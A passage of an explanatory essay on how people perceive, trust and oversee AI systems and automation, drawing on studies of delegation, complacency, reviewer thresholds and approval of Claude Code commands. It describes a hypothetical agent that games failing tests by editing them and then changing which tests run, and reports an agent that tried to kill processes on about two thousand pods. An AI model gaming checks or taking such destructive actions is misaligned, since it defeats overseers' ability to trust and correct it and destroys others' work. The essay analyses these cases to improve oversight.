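The AI's bias is its choice minus the average human choice. A person with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1, so the equation gives the average human choice plus the whole bias, which equals the AI's choice. The person's own taste gets more weight as ρ rises, and the person notices less of the difference between the AI and people in general as r falls.

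Take an illustrative case in which the average human choice is 50 and the AI chooses 80, so its bias is 30. A user would choose 40, and has ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.3. The prediction is

0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 + 30 + 9 = 55.

The user's prediction is 25 too low. Underestimating the bias accounts for 21 of this, and the user's own lower choice accounts for the other 4. The values measured for GPT-4o were below 0.3, and with r = 0.15 the user would predict 50.5, almost the same as the average person's choice.

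People's own preferences do not fully explain their mistakes about the AI. If people knew what the AI does and only shifted their estimates towards their own preferences, r and ρ would add up to 1. In the experiment, they added up to between 0.28 and 0.60.

### How a better system can leave its user worse off

These errors matter when people decide whether to delegate. He and colleagues give the example of someone asked to donate to a charity. The donor has a general idea of how effective charities are, but would have to study this one's accounts and record to judge it. The donor can do that, give a standard amount without looking, or let an AI decide. In the model, the loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the best decision for that user.

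A user with average preferences believes the AI will be off by only r times its true bias. Loss is the square of the error, so the user expects a loss of r² times the AI's mean squared bias. In the illustrative numbers that follow, r = 0.5, so r² = 0.25, and the user's loss from deciding alone is 10.

| AI's mean squared bias | Loss the user expects from delegating | What the user does | What the user actually loses |
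|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | Decides alone | 10 |
| 30 | 7.5 | Delegates | 30 |
| 8 | 2 | Delegates | 8 |

When the bias measure falls from 50 to 30, the AI improves but the user's loss triples, because the improvement leads the user to start delegating before the system is good enough. This user delegates at any figure below 40, whereas a user with accurate beliefs would wait until it fell below 10. Once the user is delegating, further improvements help. The danger is therefore greatest around the point at which people first decide that a system is good enough, and a low r makes them reach that point early. With r = 0.15, close to the values in the experiment, the user would delegate at any figure below about 444.

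Equally oddly, self-projection can leave a user with unusual tastes better off than one with more typical tastes. Suppose an AI always makes the best choice for the average person, deciding alone still means a loss of 10, and ρ = 0.4, so users expect the AI's choice to be 40 per cent of the way from the average person's ideal to their own. A user whose ideal is 4 units from the average expects a loss of (0.6 × 4)², or 5.76, so they delegate, but they actually lose 4², or 16. A user 6 units from the average expects to lose 12.96 by delegating, so they decide alone and lose 10.

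The calculation covers a single decision and leaves out anything users might learn from the results. A person who kept losing 30 would presumably notice eventually. Noticing is harder when the loss is a matter of taste, because the user sees one donation to one charity but never the choice that careful study would have led to.

### Judging ability by what people find hard

People still bring human expectations to questions with right answers, even though these give users better feedback. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) measured the difficulty of 414 school mathematics problems by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 per cent correctly, compared with 67 per cent for people, and its successes were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Participants nevertheless expected it to do worse on the problems that were harder for people.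 The effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's results, which suggests that they allowed for some difference but not enough.

They also judged ChatGPT as they would judge a person. Their opinion of it fell more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and rose more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one. This reasoning works well for a schoolchild, who is unlikely to manage algebra without arithmetic, but poorly for a system in which the two skills are unrelated.

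In a further experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people could learn how best to divide work between humans and an AI. Humans were right 78 per cent of the time on one set of problems and 23 per cent on a harder set. The AI was right 66 per cent of the time on both, so the best policy was to use humans for the easy set and the AI for the hard one. Participants made 60 choices, learning each time whether the human or AI they had picked was right, and then settled on a policy for ten problems of each kind.

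Half of the participants dealt with an AI that had a name and seemed to type its answers, in a text that described it in the active voice. The others dealt with a "black box" without these features. In the first group, 34 per cent gave the AI all twenty problems, compared with 15 per cent in the second, and 55 per cent chose the best policy, compared with 73 per cent. Giving the AI every problem would yield 13.2 correct answers on average instead of 14.4, so the mistake had a small effect on the score. The groups had fewer than 60 people each, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the typing or the grammar. Both groups had the same evidence about the system's performance, but the human presentation made participants worse at using it.

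People may also expect an AI to have a single general level of ability. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer sixteen sets of trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to infer from these estimates how able participants believed their partners were. The method treats a score as the result of ability minus question difficulty, and works out both from many scores because neither can be observed directly.

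Participants expected an AI's abilities in the four subjects to be much more closely correlated than another person's. The real pattern was similar for the human and AI partners, and most participants had seen their partner's score after every set. Anyone who believes this while overseeing a system will check its weakest subject too little after seeing good results in its strongest.

Kelly and colleagues found that participants' estimates of their own abilities predicted what they expected of an AI partner less well than what they expected of a human one. This fits poorly with the idea that people simply see themselves in an AI. Without feedback, participants thought an AI would beat them by 3 questions out of 12, and another person by only 0.8. Perhaps people think an AI is more capable than they are but assume it wants what they want. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to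 settle this.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how far people generalize from a single observation. They collected 18,972 cases in which someone estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had done on another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise it. When they did, they could be badly wrong. Some raised their opinion of Llama-2, a model from Meta, after it correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football team, but it then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording.

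Such errors can make a more capable system perform worse in use than a less capable one. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Users see that the first model is limited and give it only arithmetic, so it makes no mistakes. When they see the second model solve multivariable problems, they conclude that it can do all mathematics and also give it single-variable problems, which it gets wrong.

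To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a small program to imitate people's revisions and used it to estimate where people would expect each of eight models to succeed. GPT-4 matched these expectations best when a wrong answer mattered no more than a missed opportunity, but worst when users had to be 99 per cent sure before relying on an answer. This reversal is tentative, because at the strictest setting all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expectations came from the program, not from people making decisions with something at stake.

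Today's models would probably pass most of the tests that these older ones failed. Users still can't infer from this where the remaining failures are, and they may miss them if they look among the tasks they find difficult themselves.

### Reading a model's reasoning as a train of thought

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, which seems to let people avoid guessing at how the models work. The text reads like someone thinking aloud, with remarks like "Hmm" and "Okay, let's see". *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in such a text influence later ones.

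They took reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for simple school mathematics problems. To test whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They turned off randomness in the model's word choice so that only the deletion could cause a change.

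In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. At one point it writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Readers had to pick the earlier sentence that this one depended on. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model instead began writing about what it should find first. The sentence restating the problem, including the 60 metres, was the more obvious choice, but the model presumably did not need it because the same facts were in the question.

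Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions, each with four options, and were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Nobody reached 50 per cent, and neither familiarity with AI nor extra time helped. On the questions where at least half the readers agreed, their shared answer was right only about 40 per cent of the time. Readers scored 38 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21 per cent on Qwen-3's. The below-chance score suggests that readers had a definite but wrong idea of how Qwen-3's reasoning worked.

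The test is demanding, and it concerns the model's next sentence rather than its final answer. A model that lost the "step by step" remark might take a slightly different route and still get the sum right. Deleting one sentence at a time also misses the effect of any fact that the text states twice. Levy and colleagues did not give readers the same task with reasoning written by people, so nobody knows how much better they would have done with it. An overseer who checks whether a model's reasoning mentions deleting a file has an easier job than these readers had. The result counts mainly against the more ambitious practice of reading the text to find out why the model reached its conclusion. An operator who corrects the step that looks decisive may be changing a sentence that the model hardly used.

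Claude gave its false explanation of how it had added two numbers after doing the addition. In the reasoning texts, the words do contribute to the answer, but not in the way a human reader assumes.

### Trust

The best-known evidence that human features increase trust comes from a driving simulator. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley had 100 people drive an ordinary car, ride in one that controlled its own steering and speed, or ride in the same self-driving car with a name, Iris, and a woman's voice. People trusted Iris most, although the name and voice did not change how well the car drove. If operators judge reliability partly by such features, a manufacturer can raise their trust without improving the machine.

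Human features do not always raise trust, because they also raise expectations. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. It usually gives useful answers, but sometimes misunderstands and answers a different question. To explain their test, they imagine a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. One reply explains where in the car to fit the seat, and another recommends a brand of baby food. Neither reply helps the parent choose a brand, but a person could easily make the first mistake and would hardly make the second.

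The researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents real errors of both types that other parents had rated equally useless. The less humanlike errors reduced trust by 75 per cent more. Afterwards, 39 per cent of the parents who had seen them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 per cent of those who had seen the more humanlike errors. Confusing car seats with baby food would be a sign of general incompetence in a person, but it was a sign of very little in Dewey, so some parents rejected a mostly reliable source for a poor reason. The opposite problem is more worrying for oversight. People will trust a system for longer than its record justifies if all its mistakes look reasonable.

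Too much trust in a machine is not enough to show that people attribute a mind to it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes practitioners who see strong results on standard tests, assume the results extend to untested tasks, and reduce their effort and oversight. It cites research in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. Reading too much into a test score could produce this misplaced trust without any anthropomorphism, and so could automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence.

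The kind of mind people attribute also matters. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about an imaginary office assistant called Corion. Some versions described Corion as autonomous, able to switch itself on and change its own goals, and others as sentient, able to enjoy a cool breeze and stay content for hours. Participants then rated Corion's abilities and gave their views on AI in general.

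Describing Corion as sentient did more than describing it as autonomous to make people see a mind in it and think that AI systems deserve fair treatment. Describing it as autonomous more consistently led people to see AI as more harmful, but the effect was small, about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and support for banning advanced AI did not increase. So an AI companion that talks about its feelings may attract sympathy without much suspicion, even if it can act as freely as a system that people find threatening.

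People also inferred traits that the description didn't mention. When it covered only Corion's feelings, people who read that Corion had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who read that it felt nothing. When the text stated separately whether Corion was autonomous, feelings made much less difference to that rating. Plain statements about what a system can and cannot do therefore seem to limit such inferences. Pauketat and colleagues measured attitudes to a fictional machine, and nobody in their experiments had to supervise one. It is still unknown whether an operator who believes that a system can suffer would hesitate to shut it down.

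### Blame

Blame is useful in oversight because it directs attention to whoever can prevent the next failure. An engineer or manager can answer for a decision and change it, whereas holding a program morally responsible doesn't identify anyone who can. Batya Friedman interviewed 29 male computer-science students for *"It's the Computer's Fault"* (1995). Of these, 83 per cent (about 24) attributed decision-making or intentions to computers, and 21 per cent (about 6) consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. Most of those who described computers as making decisions did not consistently blame them, so talk of a program "deciding" something is weak evidence that the speaker has lost track of who is responsible. Even so, some of the students blamed computers for errors although they were training to write programs themselves.

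In the driving experiment, every ride included a nearly unavoidable accident that another driver caused. People blamed the self-driving car more than they blamed an ordinary car, but they blamed it less when it had Iris's name and voice. Waytz, Heafner and Epley link this leniency to trust, since someone who thinks a car is competent will look elsewhere for the cause of a crash. The lenient passengers were right in this case, because the other driver was at fault. Excusing the car for its own errors would damage oversight, but the experiment doesn't show that passengers would do this. If they did, the operators most attached to a system would be the slowest to report its faults.

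Attributing too much agency to a system can hide the role of the people who built and approved it, but treating it as a neutral tool can put all the blame on the person using it. Subpostmasters were held responsible for the shortfalls Horizon reported because others assumed the system was reliable and therefore looked for a human culprit.

### Mistaking an agent for a tool

Failing to recognise an agent is also a mistake, and sometimes does more harm than seeing one that isn't there. Freire and colleagues describe the psychologist Justin Barrett's theory that people detect agents too readily because their ancestors lost only a little time by mistaking a bush moving in the wind for a predator, but could die if they mistook a predator for the wind. The theory is about evolution and is hard to test, but the same comparison applies to anyone who supervises an AI agent. Dismissing goal-directed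 behaviour as a malfunction can leave it free to continue, which can be worse than spending an afternoon investigating an innocent malfunction.

An ordinary program does not search for a way around a repair, but an AI agent might. Once Fujitsu had corrected the code behind the Dalmellington bug, Horizon did not look for another way to record a transfer four times. Suppose an operator tells an AI agent to make a failing set of software tests pass, finds that it has edited the tests, and blocks it from doing so. The agent might then change the settings that decide which tests run. An operator who thinks of the agent as a tool would see two unrelated glitches and repair each. Asking what the agent is trying to achieve would show the operator that both are routes to the same result, so the operator can look for a third before the agent finds it.

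The models that turned malicious after training on secretly insecure code are a real example of the same difficulty. Someone who regards a model as a tool would see the insecure code as a defect in one function, with no bearing on what the model says in conversation. The persona theory, however, gives a reason to check everything else the model does.

Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, within aims and limits set by people, and that need not have humanlike intentions or moral responsibility. The term helps separate predicting an agent's behaviour from projecting human qualities onto it, which operators tend to confuse. If operators expect an agent to work around an obstacle, they can check that prediction against its record. Expecting it to stop where a decent colleague would is anthropomorphic projection, unless its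 record supports that too.

An operator who sees every error as part of a plot will also waste time, may learn to ignore real warnings, and will predict the system no better than one who thinks of it as a friend. In the experiment on dividing up mathematics problems, the people who did best had a black box and sixty results to learn from. They had not been told that the AI was a colleague or that it was a simple instrument.

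## Can a person who mostly watches still intervene in time?

An operator who knows what to expect from a system can still step in too late. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss at the company with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. During a long session, the agent tried to kill processes on roughly two thousand pods, the small units in which a computer cluster runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. A separate program that checks each action flagged the commands before they ran.

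Suppose the only check had been an engineer watching the session. To notice the problem, she would have had to be reading when the command came up, after a long run of harmless ones. To diagnose it, she would have needed to know what was running on those pods. Then she would have had to decide whether to stop the agent, knowing that most stops only waste time. To act, she would have needed a control that worked faster than the deletions. Finally, to hand the task back, she would have had to tell the agent what to leave alone, or it might have tried the same clean-up by another route. The first four steps together have to take less time than the system needs to do damage.

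Pilots have failed at most of these steps. Some did not notice that symbols had vanished from a display, and the MD-88 captain misdiagnosed his climb. The crew that was told to break off its final descent could not release the approach mode, and the crew that started a late descent by hand ran into trouble when the computer resumed control.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about factories and power stations, is the classic explanation of why watching is so hard. Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The remaining tasks are an arbitrary collection that nobody has planned as a job, and they are the difficult ones, because the easy ones have been automated. The operator also has to watch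 the automatic system and either take over or call someone when it goes wrong.

Bainbridge thought people could not do the watching. Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 had found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can replace the person, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Good automation can also hide a developing fault. If a tank has a slow leak, a controller may keep the level steady by opening the inlet valve further and further, so the operator sees a normal level until the valve is fully open.

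Even an operator whose attention never flagged could not check in real time that a computer was following its rules correctly, because a company installs a computer to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear what standard to apply if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That description is too strong for work in which checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with MACSYMA's integrals. It fits a plant controller or a benefits system better, because the operator has no quick test of a right answer.

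It is hard to take over a process without knowing what it has been doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. By the time they took over, they had predicted what it would do and partly decided how to respond. An operator called to an automated plant by an alarm has had no such preparation, and anyone who must act at once has to do so on minimal information. The operator is also out of practice, because automation has removed the daily work that kept their skills fresh. Yet the call comes when something is already wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual.

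Bainbridge's advice depended on how fast things go wrong. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge advised against building the plant if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. On this view, whether a person can intervene in time is largely decided before they start monitoring.

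She ran no experiment for the paper, and some of her evidence is anecdotal, such as her account of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. But a review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

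### Measuring the watcher

Psychologists call the failure to check a machine that usually works complacency. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a simple flight simulation had to steer and manage fuel by hand while an automatic system looked after the engines. They detected about 33 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82 per cent when its reliability kept changing. When watching the engines was their only task, they did very well in both cases. So complacency in this experiment was partly a decision to pay less attention to the one task of three that the automation seemed to be handling, which was reasonable as long as the automation worked.

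Automation bias can occur even when people can see evidence that the machine is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students in a simulated cockpit a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce certain events, students using it responded correctly to only 59 per cent of them, although the gauges in front of them were accurate. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the same events. Some students with the aid also followed its advice when the gauges contradicted it. Experts can be misled too. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites research in which wrong AI output led radiologists away from diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

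The time people need to take over has been studied most in self-driving cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing was wrong. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and tended to take longer if they had been reading. A car at 70 miles an hour covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The drivers knew there was no emergency and could take their time. A frightened driver would probably grab the wheel sooner, but might not understand the road any sooner. Not every driver stops watching the road. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025), Vasta and Biondi describe earlier findings as mixed, with some studies recording many more glances away from the road.

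In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, on tasks from process control to air traffic control, to see whether more automation makes the trade-off worse. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it took over later stages or did more within a stage. For each experiment they ranked the systems by degree of automation, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

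More automation generally meant better performance while it worked (an average correlation of +0.51), but worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (an average of −0.34). People's awareness of what was going on also fell as automation increased, though less consistently (−0.29). The researchers named this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

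The effect was strongest when designs went from analysing information to choosing the action. Among experiments that compared these two kinds of design, the correlation was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. If a hospital system only reports a likely diagnosis, the doctor still has to think about treatment. If it also picks the treatment, the doctor no longer does the thinking that would have prepared them to notice a bad choice.

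The −0.90 comes from six experiments at most. The method also recorded only which differences were statistically significant, not how large they were, and most of the experiments used students as operators. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex plants, accept that the meta-analysis chose its experiments reasonably but doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, whose emergent behaviour is absent from laboratory tasks. Their caution applies mostly to the numbers. An engineer could not use −0.34 to calculate how late a control-room crew will act, but the direction of the effect agrees with the pilots' accounts and Bainbridge's reasoning.

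### Ten harmful actions in a thousand

Even an attentive reviewer has to decide how suspicious an action must look before stopping it, and that decision is harder when harm is rare. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A strict reviewer catches 70 per cent of the harmful actions and stops 5 per cent of the harmless ones, while a lenient reviewer catches 40 per cent of the harmful actions and stops 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

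| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Harmless actions stopped | About 50 of 990 | About 10 of 990 |
| All stops | About 57 | About 14 |
| Share of stops that were right | 12 per cent | 29 per cent |
| Harmful actions missed | 3 | 6 |

Only one action in 100 is harmful, so the strict reviewer is wrong in nearly nine stops out of ten, even though that reviewer stops only 5 per cent of harmless actions. The lenient reviewer looks more competent to colleagues but lets through twice as much harm.

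The two reviewers are about equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements, assumes that each action produces some level of suspicion and that the reviewer stops every action above a threshold. It also assumes that the levels for harmful and harmless actions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, measures how well the reviewer can tell the two kinds of action apart. The strict reviewer's rates imply a distance of 0.52 + 1.64 = 2.2, and the lenient reviewer's imply −0.25 + 2.33 = 2.1. The reviewers differ almost entirely in their thresholds, so telling the lenient one to be stricter would prevent more harm but also cause more false alarms.

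Being strict prevents three more harmful actions but causes about 40 more needless stops, or roughly 13 for each harm prevented. If a needless stop takes a minute and a harmful action destroys a week's work, being strict is well worth it. But each needless stop immediately loses the reviewer time and annoys a colleague, while a missed harm may surface weeks later in someone else's accounts. Experience also encourages leniency, because a reviewer who approves everything is right 99 per cent of the time. A reviewer who keeps getting this feedback will tend to unintentionally raise the threshold for stopping an action.

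This problem gets worse as the system improves. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, the strict reviewer still makes about 51 stops, and on average fewer than one is right. *The Scaling Paradox* cites theoretical work by Bastani and Cachon (2025) that reaches a similar conclusion about contracts: it becomes harder for an employer to give overseers an incentive to stay alert as an AI system becomes more reliable.

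### Approving an agent's commands

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve actions one at a time. According to Anthropic, users approved 97 per cent of these requests. They were not necessarily careless, because if 99 per cent of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent.

A better test needs commands known to be dangerous. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after the tester had answered 50 or more requests.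 The automated check, a classifier, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Using both would have blocked 943 commands instead of the 937 the classifier blocked alone. In this experiment, human review added almost nothing to the classifier, catching only about one in twenty of the commands it missed (6 of 116).

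Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, and the experiment favours the check in some ways. The testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also does not say how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in the experiment, which leaves the second row of the table above blank for both. That omission matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

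The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, and it fits both wandering attention and a rising threshold. Outside the experiment, people who tired of approval requests could turn them off, and 62 per cent of users had at some time either bypassed approvals altogether or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed before starting work. Plans come up less often than commands and concern what the user wants, which the user knows better than the program does.

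### When people interrupt

Approving every step is only one way to oversee an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a February study from before the change of default, looked at how habits shift with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

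Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the rise could occur because users who have switched approvals off can no longer object by refusing an action and have to interrupt instead. People who found the agent frustrating may also have left long before their 750th session. The number of interruptions also does not measure how many harmful actions finished before anyone stepped in.

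Claude classified the reasons people gave for interrupting, and most were about getting the work done. In 32 per cent of cases people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. When the agent asks a question, the operator can skip the first stage, noticing the problem, but only if the agent has recognised the problem itself.

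The most detailed record of such interventions comes from web browsing. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people each do 20 tasks with an agent that operated a web browser, such as finding a flight within a budget. Participants could pause the agent, act themselves and let it resume. The researchers computed four measures for each person:

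- Frequency is the number of interventions divided by the total number of steps.
- Intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
- Position is how far through the task the human steps came, on average, from 0 to 1.
- Handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent acted again.

If the user does steps 6 and 7 of a ten-step task and the agent does the rest, there is one intervention, so frequency is 1/10, intensity is 2/8 = 0.25, position is (0.6 + 0.7)/2 = 0.65, and the handback rate is 1. If the user instead does steps 9 and 10, frequency and intensity stay the same, but position rises to 0.95 and the handback rate falls to 0, because the user finishes the task rather than correcting the agent and handing control back.

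Guo and colleagues used these measures to sort people into four groups. The first rarely intervened. The second intervened seldom and late, then kept control. The third intervened often and traded control back and forth. The fourth intervened early and briefly, and nearly always handed control back. The researchers set the sorting program to find four groups, and the groups were small, with only 20 people in total, so the types are best taken as descriptions of these participants. On tasks the researchers set, people took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps, and on tasks they chose themselves, 0.9 of 7.0.

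Users stepped in when the agent chose a filter before finishing a search, repeated a useless action or got stuck on a drop-down menu. Sometimes they discovered what they wanted only by watching. Some users, for example, asked for toothpaste without naming a brand and objected when the agent picked the wrong one. A few stopped the agent in advance because an earlier attempt had gone wrong and they feared a mistake they could not undo.

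The researchers then trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the user was about to intervene, so that the agent could ask first. The trained models predicted this 61 to 63 per cent better than the same models without the training, and users rated agents that used the predictions 36.8 per cent more useful. However, such a model learns when people do intervene, which is not always when they should. If users habitually overlook a certain kind of error, a model that imitates them perfectly will not predict an intervention when that error occurs.

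People remain heavily involved even at companies that build these systems. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is stronger evidence that the agents still needed people than that people were overseeing them, because the figure includes both engineers who explain what a feature is for and engineers who stop a dangerous deletion.

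### Overruling a system that was right

An operator can also intervene when the system is right. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read ten written accounts of events such as car accidents, half of them deceptive. Each account came with a verdict that participants believed came from an AI lie detector, described to some as 54 per cent accurate and to others as 89 per cent accurate. Participants followed the verdicts more closely when told the detector was 89 per cent accurate. But the more confident a verdict was, the further they departed from it, especially when the verdict was that the writer had lied. Their changes either made the system's judgements less accurate or made no difference. In an earlier study that the paper describes, an algorithm was right 69 per cent of the time on its own, but accuracy fell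 to chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

Participants tended to overestimate their ability to detect lies, which partly explained the result. The researchers also point to people's habit of assuming honesty and to the social consequences of calling someone a liar. Reluctance to accuse need not be a mistake. Someone who thinks a false accusation is worse than a missed lie should demand stronger evidence before accusing, even if that means fewer correct verdicts. At the Post Office, by contrast, the people in charge believed the accounting system's figures over the subpostmasters' denials.

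*The Scaling Paradox* cites a study of retail managers who also did not always follow a pricing system's profitable recommendations, because they did not trust it. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that operators let the computer assign most tasks when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy and had the least time to check whether it was wrong.

An employer therefore can't improve oversight just by urging staff to trust the system less. The same person may fail to check a gauge that shows no warning, yet reject a correct accusation. An operator who overrules a system rarely learns what would have happened otherwise. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2026), in theoretical work also cited in *The Scaling Paradox*, conclude that for similar reasons people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are.

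### Does required review make a system safer?

Governments often let agencies use an algorithm provided a person reviews its decisions. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and criticized the practice in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some of the policies prohibited decisions made solely by a machine, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

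Green objected first that the evidence shows people mostly cannot do what these policies require. They defer to bad advice, overrule good advice and do not reliably correct an algorithm's biases. He also objected that the policies do harm. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can answer its critics by promising that an official will make the final decision. This removes the political obstacle to using the algorithm without fixing its faults. When a decision turns out badly, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved it.

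He proposed to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned human review works. The public could then examine that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price accept much of the evidence but argue that catching errors is only one reason to put a person in a process. A person can also stop the whole system in an emergency, treat the people it affects with respect, slow things down, or be someone whom a court can hold to account. A reviewer who is poor at spotting errors might still do some of these jobs well. They say lawmakers should specify which job the person is meant to do and provide the means to do it. This is a better reply to the claim that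 review is useless than to the claim about legitimacy, since an agency could still cite a reviewer's respectful manner to defend a faulty algorithm.

Green's critics can also point out that a reviewer's performance depends on what she knows. The testers who approved dangerous commands had no more information than the classifier did, while the people who corrected the Dalmellington errors had more than the system because they knew how much cash had moved. A caseworker who has met a claimant may likewise have information that the benefits program lacks. Requiring her to review the program's decisions could then prevent mistakes, provided she has the time and authority to act on what she knows. This is a reason to test each arrangement, which Green also wants.

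Anthropic did test its reviewers, found that they performed poorly and replaced most of their approvals with a program. Green's other condition was not met, because Anthropic sells the product, ran the comparison and decided the outcome itself. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

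## Does training give operators the understanding they need?

When people review a system badly, their employer usually trains them. A course can teach procedures, how the system works, or where it fails. Procedures are the quickest to teach, but they help least in the unexpected situations where operators have to intervene. Teaching how the system works should correct the wrong mental models behind many automation surprises, but two experiments, about forty years apart, had opposite results on whether it helps.

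### A control panel with and without an explanation

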